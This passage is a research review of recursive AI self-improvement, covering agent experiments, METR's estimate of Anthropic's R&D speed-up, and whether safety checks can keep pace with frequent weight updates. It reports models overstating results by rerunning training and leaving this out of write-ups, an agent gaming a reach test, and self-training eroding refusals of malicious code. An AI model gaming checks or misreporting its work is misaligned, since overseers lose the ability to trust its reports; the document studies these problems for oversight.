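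The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) counts a comparable further improvement that a successor makes with less work as a recursive gain, so this difference would matter if it held up. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each arm had only three runs, and they say a decisive test would cost too much.

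### Most of the gain comes first

An experiment with improvers that never change can isolate how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which is one of the quantities in the growth models. In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to turn a base model with a simple harness into a capable agent. The tasks included repairing software and handling customer service requests. Each improver had 24 hours and four AI chips, and could change the weights, the harness or both.

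GPT-6 Astra did best, raising the average score of a model with nine billion weights from 1.1% to 31.2% across five kinds of task. The version tuned by the model's developer, run in a separately built reference harness, scored 37.4%. Xiao and colleagues found that the first version the improver tested brought the largest gain in 25 of 28 runs that improved on the starting system. That version typically provided about three-quarters of the total gain. In longer runs, the chance that a new version would beat the best so far fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the later attempts.

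The base model's starting score exaggerates this pattern. It was almost zero, partly because the model could not follow the required format on some tasks, so a harness that fixed the format would produce a large first jump. The systems could still have improved after that, but the improvers rarely found ways to do it. When Xiao and colleagues put the developer's tuned model into the improvers' harnesses, it scored 6 to 16 points higher on coding tasks than the models the improvers had submitted.

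In a similar case in medicine, Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe ECG-RSI, which improves the data used to train a model on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Over three rounds, the average gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and scores on three of the benchmarks fell in the last round. Because the improver could also change, these figures do not isolate how much harder improvement became.

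Changing the weights raised scores less than changing the harness did. Among the 53 systems that used the larger model and showed no sign of cheating, the new harnesses raised the average score by 15.7 points, and training added 4.9. Astra trained the model in all six of its coding runs but submitted the original weights each time, because the trained ones scored lower. Every improver fine-tuned on fixed examples, and none used reinforcement learning, so better training methods might change this result.

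Improvements to the weights and the harness also interfered with each other. In a run on tasks that involve operating apps, the model Astra trained solved five more tasks than the untrained model. After Astra revised the harness, the trained model solved four fewer than the untrained one, and Astra had to train the model again to restore the benefit. Trained weights generally depended on their harness. When Xiao and colleagues moved 35 sets of trained weights, each from its own harness, to the reference harness, the average score fell from 19.8% to 2.6%, though the same move raised the score of the developer's tuned model from 30.2% to 37.8%. In Burtsev's model, losses of this kind would reduce χ, the fraction of an improvement that survives to help with the next one.

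The better improvers were mainly better at acting on results. When training did not help on command-line tasks, Qwen3.8-max decided it needed more data and trained again, whereas Astra dropped training after one comparison. Qwen3.8-max also often chose its final version based on performance on tasks related to the training data, which made it hard to tell improvement from memorisation. An improver that misjudges its results will keep building on the wrong version, even if it has more rounds.

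### Testing whether earlier improvements helped

An improver could get better because it learned from earlier improvements, or just because it had more time, data or human help. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose controls to separate these explanations.

Suppose a robot arm keeps dropping objects because its reward program scores a slipping grasp as a success. An AI editor corrects the program, the robot trains with the corrected version, and the editor keeps notes on which corrections worked. If robots trained with the editor's programs then succeed 68% of the time on new kinds of failure, compared with 60% when the same editor works without its notes, the notes have made it better at correcting reward programs. Luo and colleagues call this a frozen-knowledge control because only what the editor learned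 differs.

They also require the editor to use that knowledge to improve itself. Suppose it revises its own instructions using its notes, and the revised editor produces robots that succeed 75% of the time. That rate has to beat the 68% from before the revision; otherwise, a revision that changed nothing could pass. It also has to beat the rate achieved when the same editor revises its instructions without its notes. If that rate were also 75%, the editor would have improved itself, but what it had learned from earlier corrections would have made no difference.

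This last control is difficult when a model edits its own weights. An experimenter can delete a file of notes without otherwise changing the editor. But if the knowledge is in the weights, restoring the earlier weights also restores the earlier editor, so the two revisions would no longer have the same starting point. Luo and colleagues say that this case needs a separate control, which they do not provide.

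None of the reviewed robot studies isolates a gain of either kind. One reason is that a single repetition of both tests would take an estimated 1,200 practice attempts on real robots, even if simulations had already eliminated most of the candidates.

Judging the results is also difficult. In a simulated study that both Luo and colleagues and Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, an agent revised a robot's skills for 123 rounds. The changes it kept had passed their tests, yet the robot never completed the target task. The test for reaching an object used a sphere around the object, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every change the system accepted.

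### Whether a better agent is a better improver

Software is much cheaper to test than robots, and a few software systems come closer to meeting these requirements. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. According to Luo and colleagues, its gains soon tapered off when the original agent made every change, but continued when improved agents changed themselves. Hyperagents, a related system, also lets an agent rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. In designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, it reached a median score of 0.372 over five runs, compared with 0.213 over five runs in which that part stayed fixed.

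These experiments suggest that letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but they are not swap tests. Hyperagents also moved an evolved agent to a new subject, where it had to improve a grader of olympiad mathematics answers. It achieved a gain of 0.630, while the original agent achieved none. Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not accept this as a swap test either, because the evolved improver brought along the agent that does the grading, which may have been a better starting point.

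Work on another system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tested whether agents that are better at tasks are also better at making improvements, which is the third premise of the argument for runaway improvement. An agent's own score on coding tasks only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. A score that pooled the results of its descendants predicted this better, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.78. Because the link between task ability and the ability to improve is weak, a loop that always keeps the highest-scoring version may discard a better improver. All of these systems edit code, so the link could be stronger or weaker for models that edit their weights.

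### How a rising score can mislead

Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove three propositions about what an experimenter can infer from a loop's scores. One explains why a loop accepts about four of 99 useless changes. If luck alone determines the scores, the first proposal has a one-in-two chance of beating the starting system, the second has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. Adding these chances gives the average number of accepted changes, which is 2.9 for 25 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000. The false gain grows with the number of candidates scored, but a test on fresh tasks would show no gain on average. If every version made identical errors instead of independent ones, the loop would accept nothing.

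This kind of luck occurs in practice. Athanor is a system that automates fine-tuning research. Athanor's developers retested 23 of its best candidates, and for 19 of them the original score was higher than the average of the later ones.

Even on fresh tasks, the final grader will overstate the gain if it shares the bias of the judge inside the loop. Suppose the judge scores long answers higher, and over the run this bias adds 8 points to the score without making the answers any better. If the final grader is half as biased, it overstates the gain by 4 points. In the proposition, the overstatement is λ times the increase in bias, where λ is the degree to which the final grader shares it. Using a grader from another company doesn't guarantee that λ is zero. In the self-play study where a model's own judge became more lenient, the judge eventually passed 94% of the answers although only 20%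 were right, and judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong ones.

The remaining proposition explains why longer runs cannot replace a swap test. The possible pairings form a grid with a row for each version of the system and a column for each version of the improver. An ordinary run pairs the original improver with the original system, then the next improver with the next system, so it fills in only the diagonal. If each system fully determines its improver, repeated runs also fill in only diagonal cells, and their results will always be consistent with the choice of improver making no difference. Only an experiment that fills in a cell off the diagonal, such as one in which a later improver works on the original system, can rule that out.

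### How often researchers run the right tests

To see how often researchers collect the necessary evidence, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a preprint server for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. In 114 of the 173, researchers ran a loop and reported the results, and in 90 of those 114 they described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

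| What the study reports | Studies |
|---|---|
| A test on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Scores across rounds, among studies that claim accumulating gains | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| At least two complete runs with independently tested results | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A control with random or uninformative feedback | 17 of 90 (19%) |
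| A swap test at a matched budget, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Another 27 studies tested their systems on tasks beyond those used for development, but did not cleanly separate the two sets. About half of those studies had also used the test tasks to choose between versions. Nearly three-quarters of the 90 studies reported only one run or did not give the number of runs.

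Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 supported the claim with a comparison. Four ran a swap test at matched budgets, three ran a swap test without stating that the budgets were equal, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, and nine made some other comparison. The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, which may partly reflect which results researchers choose to publish.

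An AI assistant read every paper and proposed the classifications behind these figures, and people checked only part of its work. A person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. Among the studies in that sample that described themselves as recursive self-improvement, only 45% had tested on tasks unused for selection, and 14% had tested two or more complete runs. The 60% and 22% in the table are therefore probably too high. Another person separately classified all the comparisons between improvers, so the count of four is more reliable. With only 26 studies, however, the uncertainty range for the 15% is 6% to 34%.

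The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 20 well-known works on self-improvement, 18 of which the search had not found. Eight claimed a better improver, and only one had run a swap test at a matched budget. Some studies may have run a test without reporting it, so the census measures published evidence, not whether the systems work.

### The four swap tests

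The later improver did better in three of the four swap tests, and the fourth had mixed results. The test by Tan and colleagues gives the clearest numbers, with an improver gain of 2.3 points. In Sivia, another of the four, a learned method for updating a skill beat the initial method when both started from the same skill.

STOP, the early system that edits the code around a language model, produced the mixed result. Its developers applied the original improver and the self-improved one to the same tasks and initial solutions. The self-improved version did better when the underlying model was GPT-4, but not when it was the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This suggests that a model needs enough ability before it can usefully rewrite its own improver. Similarly, only the largest model in Fan and colleagues' experiments could repair a damaged copy of itself.

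MASS comes closest to a model that improves itself through its weights. A single model designs workflows for teams of AI agents, carries them out and judges the results. Its developers then fine-tune it on records of this work. They compared workflows designed by the original and fine-tuned models on the same tasks. Luo and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons when the same base model carried out both sets. But each model had carried out and judged workflows itself while designing them, so part of the fine-tuned model's advantage may come from its execution and judgement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also point out that AI judges scored the gains, and that one of these judges had generated the practice tasks. The model did not improve on two benchmarks where programs checked the answers.

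SpecRSI, one of the three swap tests without clearly matched budgets, also trained its improver on records of completed searches. Starting from the same released system, the trained improver added 6.9 points and the original added 5.7. This 1.2-point gap is about half the size of the one Tan and colleagues found.

Most of these studies compared the original improver with one later version, which can show that the improver got better but not that its gains compound. RSIFlow applied the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial agent. The later improvers also did better, but RSIFlow did not state that the budgets were equal.

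## Evidence from AI companies and tests of frontier models

The swap tests so far used agents and models that a research group could afford. AI helps improve AI on the largest scale inside the companies that build the leading models. At Anthropic, each generation of its Claude models writes code and runs experiments used to develop the next one.

In this loop, people decide what to build, and a new training run produces a successor with new weights. No model changes its own weights. Improvements carry over as code, training data and methods, and a full round takes months. The company as a whole, including its staff, models and chips, makes the improvements, much like the process in Burtsev's growth model. Evidence from companies can therefore show whether AI speeds up AI research and whether its help is growing, but it reveals little about how well a model could edit itself.

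Nobody can run a swap test on a whole company, because that would mean, for example, repeating Anthropic's work from 2026 with models from 2024. Estimates of AI's contribution have to come from trends and company records, or from much smaller tasks that researchers can repeat with different models.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to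 Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

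METR's alternative analyses put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's newest models also score close to the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

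It is also unclear whether progress sped up steadily or jumped once. Scores for Anthropic's public models alone fit an unchanged trend with a single jump when it introduced Mythos, a new and more capable family of models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. But dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. The distinction matters because a steeper trend could continue, whereas a jump from one new family of models would not recur every few months.

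METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would now be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

The 80% is an informed judgement by people who saw the data. Readers can examine the index scores but not most of the reasoning behind that figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR also disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process,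 and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's own estimates were a little lower. In a public document in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In April, it had described the speed-up as well short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. These estimates rise through the year, as they would if gains were compounding, but different people produced them with different methods, so they do not form a reliable series.

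METR's comparison also covers only two periods, so it shows only one change in pace. Compounding would require the pace to keep rising because each generation of models helps more than the last. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

### Counting code

Anthropic published some of its internal records in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains these figures:

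| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new production code that Claude writes | From a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Longer code counts as more output |
| Employees' estimates of their output with Mythos Preview | 4 times their output without AI (median of 130 people, March 2026) | People judge their own productivity poorly |
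| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | From 26% to 76% in six months | Another copy of Claude judged success |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model may use more lines of code than a person to do the same job, and engineers may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. METR staff, for instance, have used AI to build a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

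Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the code figure implies for researchers' productivity. If a researcher used to spend half the time writing code and half on everything else, such as thinking and designing experiments, then in the simplest economic model, total output is proportional to the square root of code output times the square root of other output. Eight times as much code then makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, even if AI does not help with anything else.

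That result barely changes under other reasonable assumptions about how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, engineers would have had no reason to produce eight times as much of it. An engineer who spends half their time coding could at most double their other work by giving up coding, so useful code could at most double too. Assumptions about the code itself affect the result more. In an early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the increase is 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and Kwa's estimates fall to about 2. Allowing for such effects, Kwa settles on about 2.5.

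When researchers become more productive, the company's research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Under one formula that Kwa cites, if computing power stays the same, research speeds up by the researchers' productivity gain raised to the power 0.55. Researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would then make research about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to METR's later estimate, but each calculation involves several guesses, so the agreement may be partly luck.

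Surveys are weaker evidence still. Developers in the early-2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic also expects the true figure for March to be somewhat lower than 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called on Anthropic to disclose its survey questions and how long employees had spent answering them.

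OpenAI has published less evidence about compounding. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. Yet The Decoder reports that Sol, the largest of the three, had carried out the fine-tuning and other late-stage training of Luna, the smallest, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout the development of new models, from debugging training systems to running experiments, and the amount of AI-generated text per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. The amount of text is a worse measure than lines of code because it includes every failed attempt.

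### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers how much more from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from 2 to 4 and computing power still contributes 1, software must contribute 3, so it has to improve three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in software research, and only labour grows, tripling the research output takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. Doubling it takes 2², or 4, times as much,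 so the full range is 4 to 9 times as much labour.

A faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Hiring used to compensate for this, but companies are not hiring much faster now, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers are now about 10 times as productive, and says Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. A factor of 10 here means that a researcher does everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast, rather than matching the output of a ten-person team, whose members would get in each other's way.

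The figure of 10 is four times Kwa's estimate. Kwa wrote four months earlier and counted only help with code, so part of the difference may be real. The rest shows how much these results depend on the assumed exponents. If Cotra is right, the improver at Anthropic has become considerably stronger within a year. But harder problems have offset much of that gain, so the pace may hold steady. Cotra thinks a further rise is more likely, because more capable models would speed up researchers even more. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

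### One task, several models

On a small, fixed task, researchers can get closer to a swap test by giving an older and a newer model the same starting point. In a METR pilot, each participant had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, working with a randomly assigned model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

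The task matters to a self-improving system because faster fine-tuning shortens each round of weight updates. But the experiment measured only one step, between two models, on one program. A test with a fully matched budget would also have to equalise the cost of running the models.

Anthropic gives each new model a similar test without a human partner. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic points out that the 52-fold speedup is a better measure of the waste in the starting code than of possible speedups in real training runs. The comparison between models is still sound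 because they all started from the same code.

Both results are narrow improver gains, because the later model improves the same starting program more than the earlier one does. They do not show why the later model is better. People designed Mythos Preview and trained it in a new run, and earlier Claude models did an unknown share of the work. Only that share would count towards a loop in which each model helps build a better successor.

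Scores on PostTrainBench, in which agents train small models, have also risen quickly. In March 2026 the best agent achieved 36% of the gain that those models' developers had achieved, and by November TrainExplorer reached 72%. TrainExplorer uses a more elaborate harness as well as newer models, so the increase does not come from the newer models alone.

It is getting harder to measure frontier models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The time horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that it was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty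 and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

### Inventing a method

All of these tasks have a clear goal. Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a new training method, which is closer to what a system would need to improve itself without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human invention that appeared too recently for either model to have read about it. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes, so the models' task was in effect to invent a better form of self-training.

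Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, the part that counted as a legitimate improvement achieved only 15%, and even that seems to have come from existing methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models then overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest one. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the reruns would inflate the score, and Fable 5 wrote that some were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, people had to check every result.

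The models also had trouble making the right idea work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing its work, had apparently learned about SDPO from their training data. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several disappointing experiments.

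InnovationEval uses a single invention, so a model could do badly through bad luck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports similar results from tests of agents on two other research questions. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the question, and that paper's original authors graded what it produced. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. A second model with a different harness failed in the same ways.

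This design helps because the graders know the subject thoroughly and the answer is not yet public. But they also know that a machine wrote the work, and they may favour their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Still, the failure to make substantial progress is too large for harsh grading alone to explain, and it agrees with Epoch AI's test.

The gap is smaller on ordinary research work. Epoch AI also gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. One researcher's earlier attempt to automate his own job had failed on every task, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model yet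 met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How both results can hold

A company can double its pace with models that fail at independent research, because it still has its researchers. METR measured people and models working together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested models alone. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

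Suppose writing code and running experiments takes 80% of the time in a research project, and deciding which experiments to run and what they mean takes the other 20%. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project becomes 3.6 times as fast. If AI made the first part instantaneous, the project would still be only 5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

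Most progress may also require few new ideas. Anthropic argues that major inventions arrive years apart, and that researchers spend the time between them scaling things up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Models are good at this work, so a model that cannot invent SDPO could still speed up progress at a company that has already invented it.

Models can beat human researchers on an open problem if people supply a way to score the results. In one Anthropic project, agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring,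 and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so the score overstated the agents' research progress.

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because each person could direct more and more work. That does not follow if compounding means that gains in the ability to improve AI grow every round. Under Amdahl's law, each further speed-up of the automated part adds less to overall speed than the one before, until people's decisions take up nearly all the time. If those decisions are 5% of the work, research could become up to 20 times as fast, which would transform the industry, but it would then stop accelerating unless AI took over the decisions too.

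### Whether judgement will catch up

The argument for runaway improvement therefore depends on whether models learn to choose good research directions. Anthropic calls it unclear whether today's training methods could produce that ability, and thinks its evidence points to a future in which people still set the directions. But it suggests that models might learn research judgement as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a time. To look for early signs, it took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview, five months later, was 64%.

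The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That figure is more relevant to whether models could replace a good researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests improvement, though the difference is about 17 moments.

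Mowshowitz thinks fully recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027, and quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data to predict that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Mowshowitz also points out that some well-informed forecasters had been too cautious, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is a reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously, but extrapolating from well-specified tasks assumes that models' judgement will improve at the same rate.

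One reason to doubt that assumption is that models get far fewer chances to learn research judgement than to learn coding or mathematics. Companies train models on those subjects with rewards that a program can check in seconds, which supplies an enormous number of external signals. Finding out whether a research direction was good may take months of experiments, and it uses a great deal of computing power. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that judgement will never emerge from more computing power and data and will have to wait for a new kind of architecture.

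Owen and Bye take a position between the two. They think AI is still far from automating AI research, but they describe progress as exceptionally fast and note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. They plan to repeat and expand InnovationEval. Each repeat will need a different invention published after the models' training data ends, and only a limited number of suitable inventions are published between that cutoff and a model's release.

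## Whether people can check the updates as fast as they are made

A model could change too fast for people to check even if its gains never compounded. Suppose a loop updates a model's weights every five hours for 30 days, and the model gains a few points of ability in total before it stops improving. The loop has still produced 144 versions, any of which might have lost a behavior that the developers rely on, such as refusing to write malicious software. Compounding depends on how much better each version is than the last at making improvements, while people's ability to keep up depends on how often the model changes, how long a check takes and how much the check misses.

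### Twenty-four versions in one evaluation

If a model updates itself every five hours and a safety evaluation takes five days, the findings will be 24 updates out of date when the evaluation ends. Five hours is a realistic interval for small models, since a round of SEAL's training took about six hours and Fan and colleagues' editing sessions took about three. At the leading companies, a full model generation still takes months.

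Hiring more evaluators solves only part of the problem. Twenty-four teams could evaluate every version, but each result would still arrive five days late. Developers can instead hold updates back, check them in groups or undo them, but each option slows development somewhat.

Gating means that no update takes effect until it passes evaluation. Each cycle then takes 125 hours, 5 to make the update and 120 to evaluate it, so the loop runs 25 times slower. Batching means making several updates and evaluating only the last version. With 24 updates in a batch, a cycle takes 240 hours, or 10 hours per update, which is half the original speed. But if a batch fails, the fault could lie in any of the 24 updates. Evaluators could search for it by repeatedly testing the middle version of the range that must contain it, which takes up to five more evaluations, or 25 days. Testing all 23 intermediate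 versions at once would take five days, but would need 23 times the staff and computing power. Neither method can identify a single faulty update if the harm built up gradually.

With rollback, the loop keeps running during the evaluation, and if the model fails, developers return to the last version that passed. Suppose evaluators take a snapshot after every 24 updates. By the time they reject one, the loop has made another 24 updates on top of it, so the developers lose 48 updates, or ten days' work. The loop progresses at about 82% of its full speed if each snapshot has a 10% chance of failing, and at a third of its full speed if the chance is 50%.

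| Procedure | Updates kept in 30 days | How far the model can get ahead of its last checked version |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 144 | 144 updates |
| Gate every update (none fail) | About 6 | 1 update |
| Batches of 24, loop waits (none fail) | 72 | 24 updates |
| Loop continues, with rollback (10% of snapshots fail) | About 118 | 48 updates |

Rolling back the weights restores the old model but does not reverse anything the newer one did. In RSI-Env, each version inherited its predecessor's files and research journal. In a system like that, a bad version's notes could mislead the restored model unless the developers rolled back the notes too.

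Frequent updates also give an imperfect evaluation more chances to miss a harmful one. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and the evaluation misses 5% of the harmful ones. The chance that at least one harmful update gets through in a month is then 0.5% with one update a month and about 51% with 144.

Reusing the same test to choose updates also lets more versions pass by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's procedure for approving updates, REUSE, is meant to keep such errors below a stated level. In their experiments, the false approval rate was as high as 20.7% with existing methods and zero with REUSE. A safety test that every update must pass would need similar protection.

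### What a reviewer can read

Reviewers might save time by reading an update instead of testing the model. Training data that the model wrote itself is the easiest kind of update to read. In the RSI-Env run on knowledge, the system trained on only 48 examples, which a person could read in an hour or so. But the largest comparison between SEAL and a simpler method used 120 million tokens of synthetic text. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. Reviewers would have to read only a sample or rely on another model.

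Code that edits weights can be much shorter. Fan and colleagues' most successful edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers, and a reviewer could understand it in seconds. But the reviewer could not tell from reading it that the model will finish more of its answers, or whether it will forget details from the start of a long document. When the same model repaired a damaged copy of itself, the repair was just as easy to read, but 19 of the 20 changes were unnecessary and together lowered accuracy.

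The resulting numbers are the hardest to interpret, because even a small adapter can hold tens of thousands of them and few would mean anything to a reader. A reviewer can still see which layers changed and by how much, and this might expose an edit in an unexpected place. However, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 sixfold.

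An edit that people can read can still have effects they didn't foresee, because the same weights serve many purposes. Even a reviewer who understands every line of an update has to run the updated model to find out what else changed.

### Whether safety survives self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such side effects by testing models before and after they improved themselves. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution". Four of the models had trained on programming tasks they generated themselves in the *Absolute Zero* project. The researchers gave each model several sets of harmful requests, and judge models rated the responses. The table shows the share of safe responses on three general tests and the share of refusals on RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious code.

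| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

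All 14 scores fell. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before the self-training and only one afterwards. The researchers also repeated the self-training on two of the models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so a developer who compared each version only with the one before it could easily have mistaken the losses for noise.

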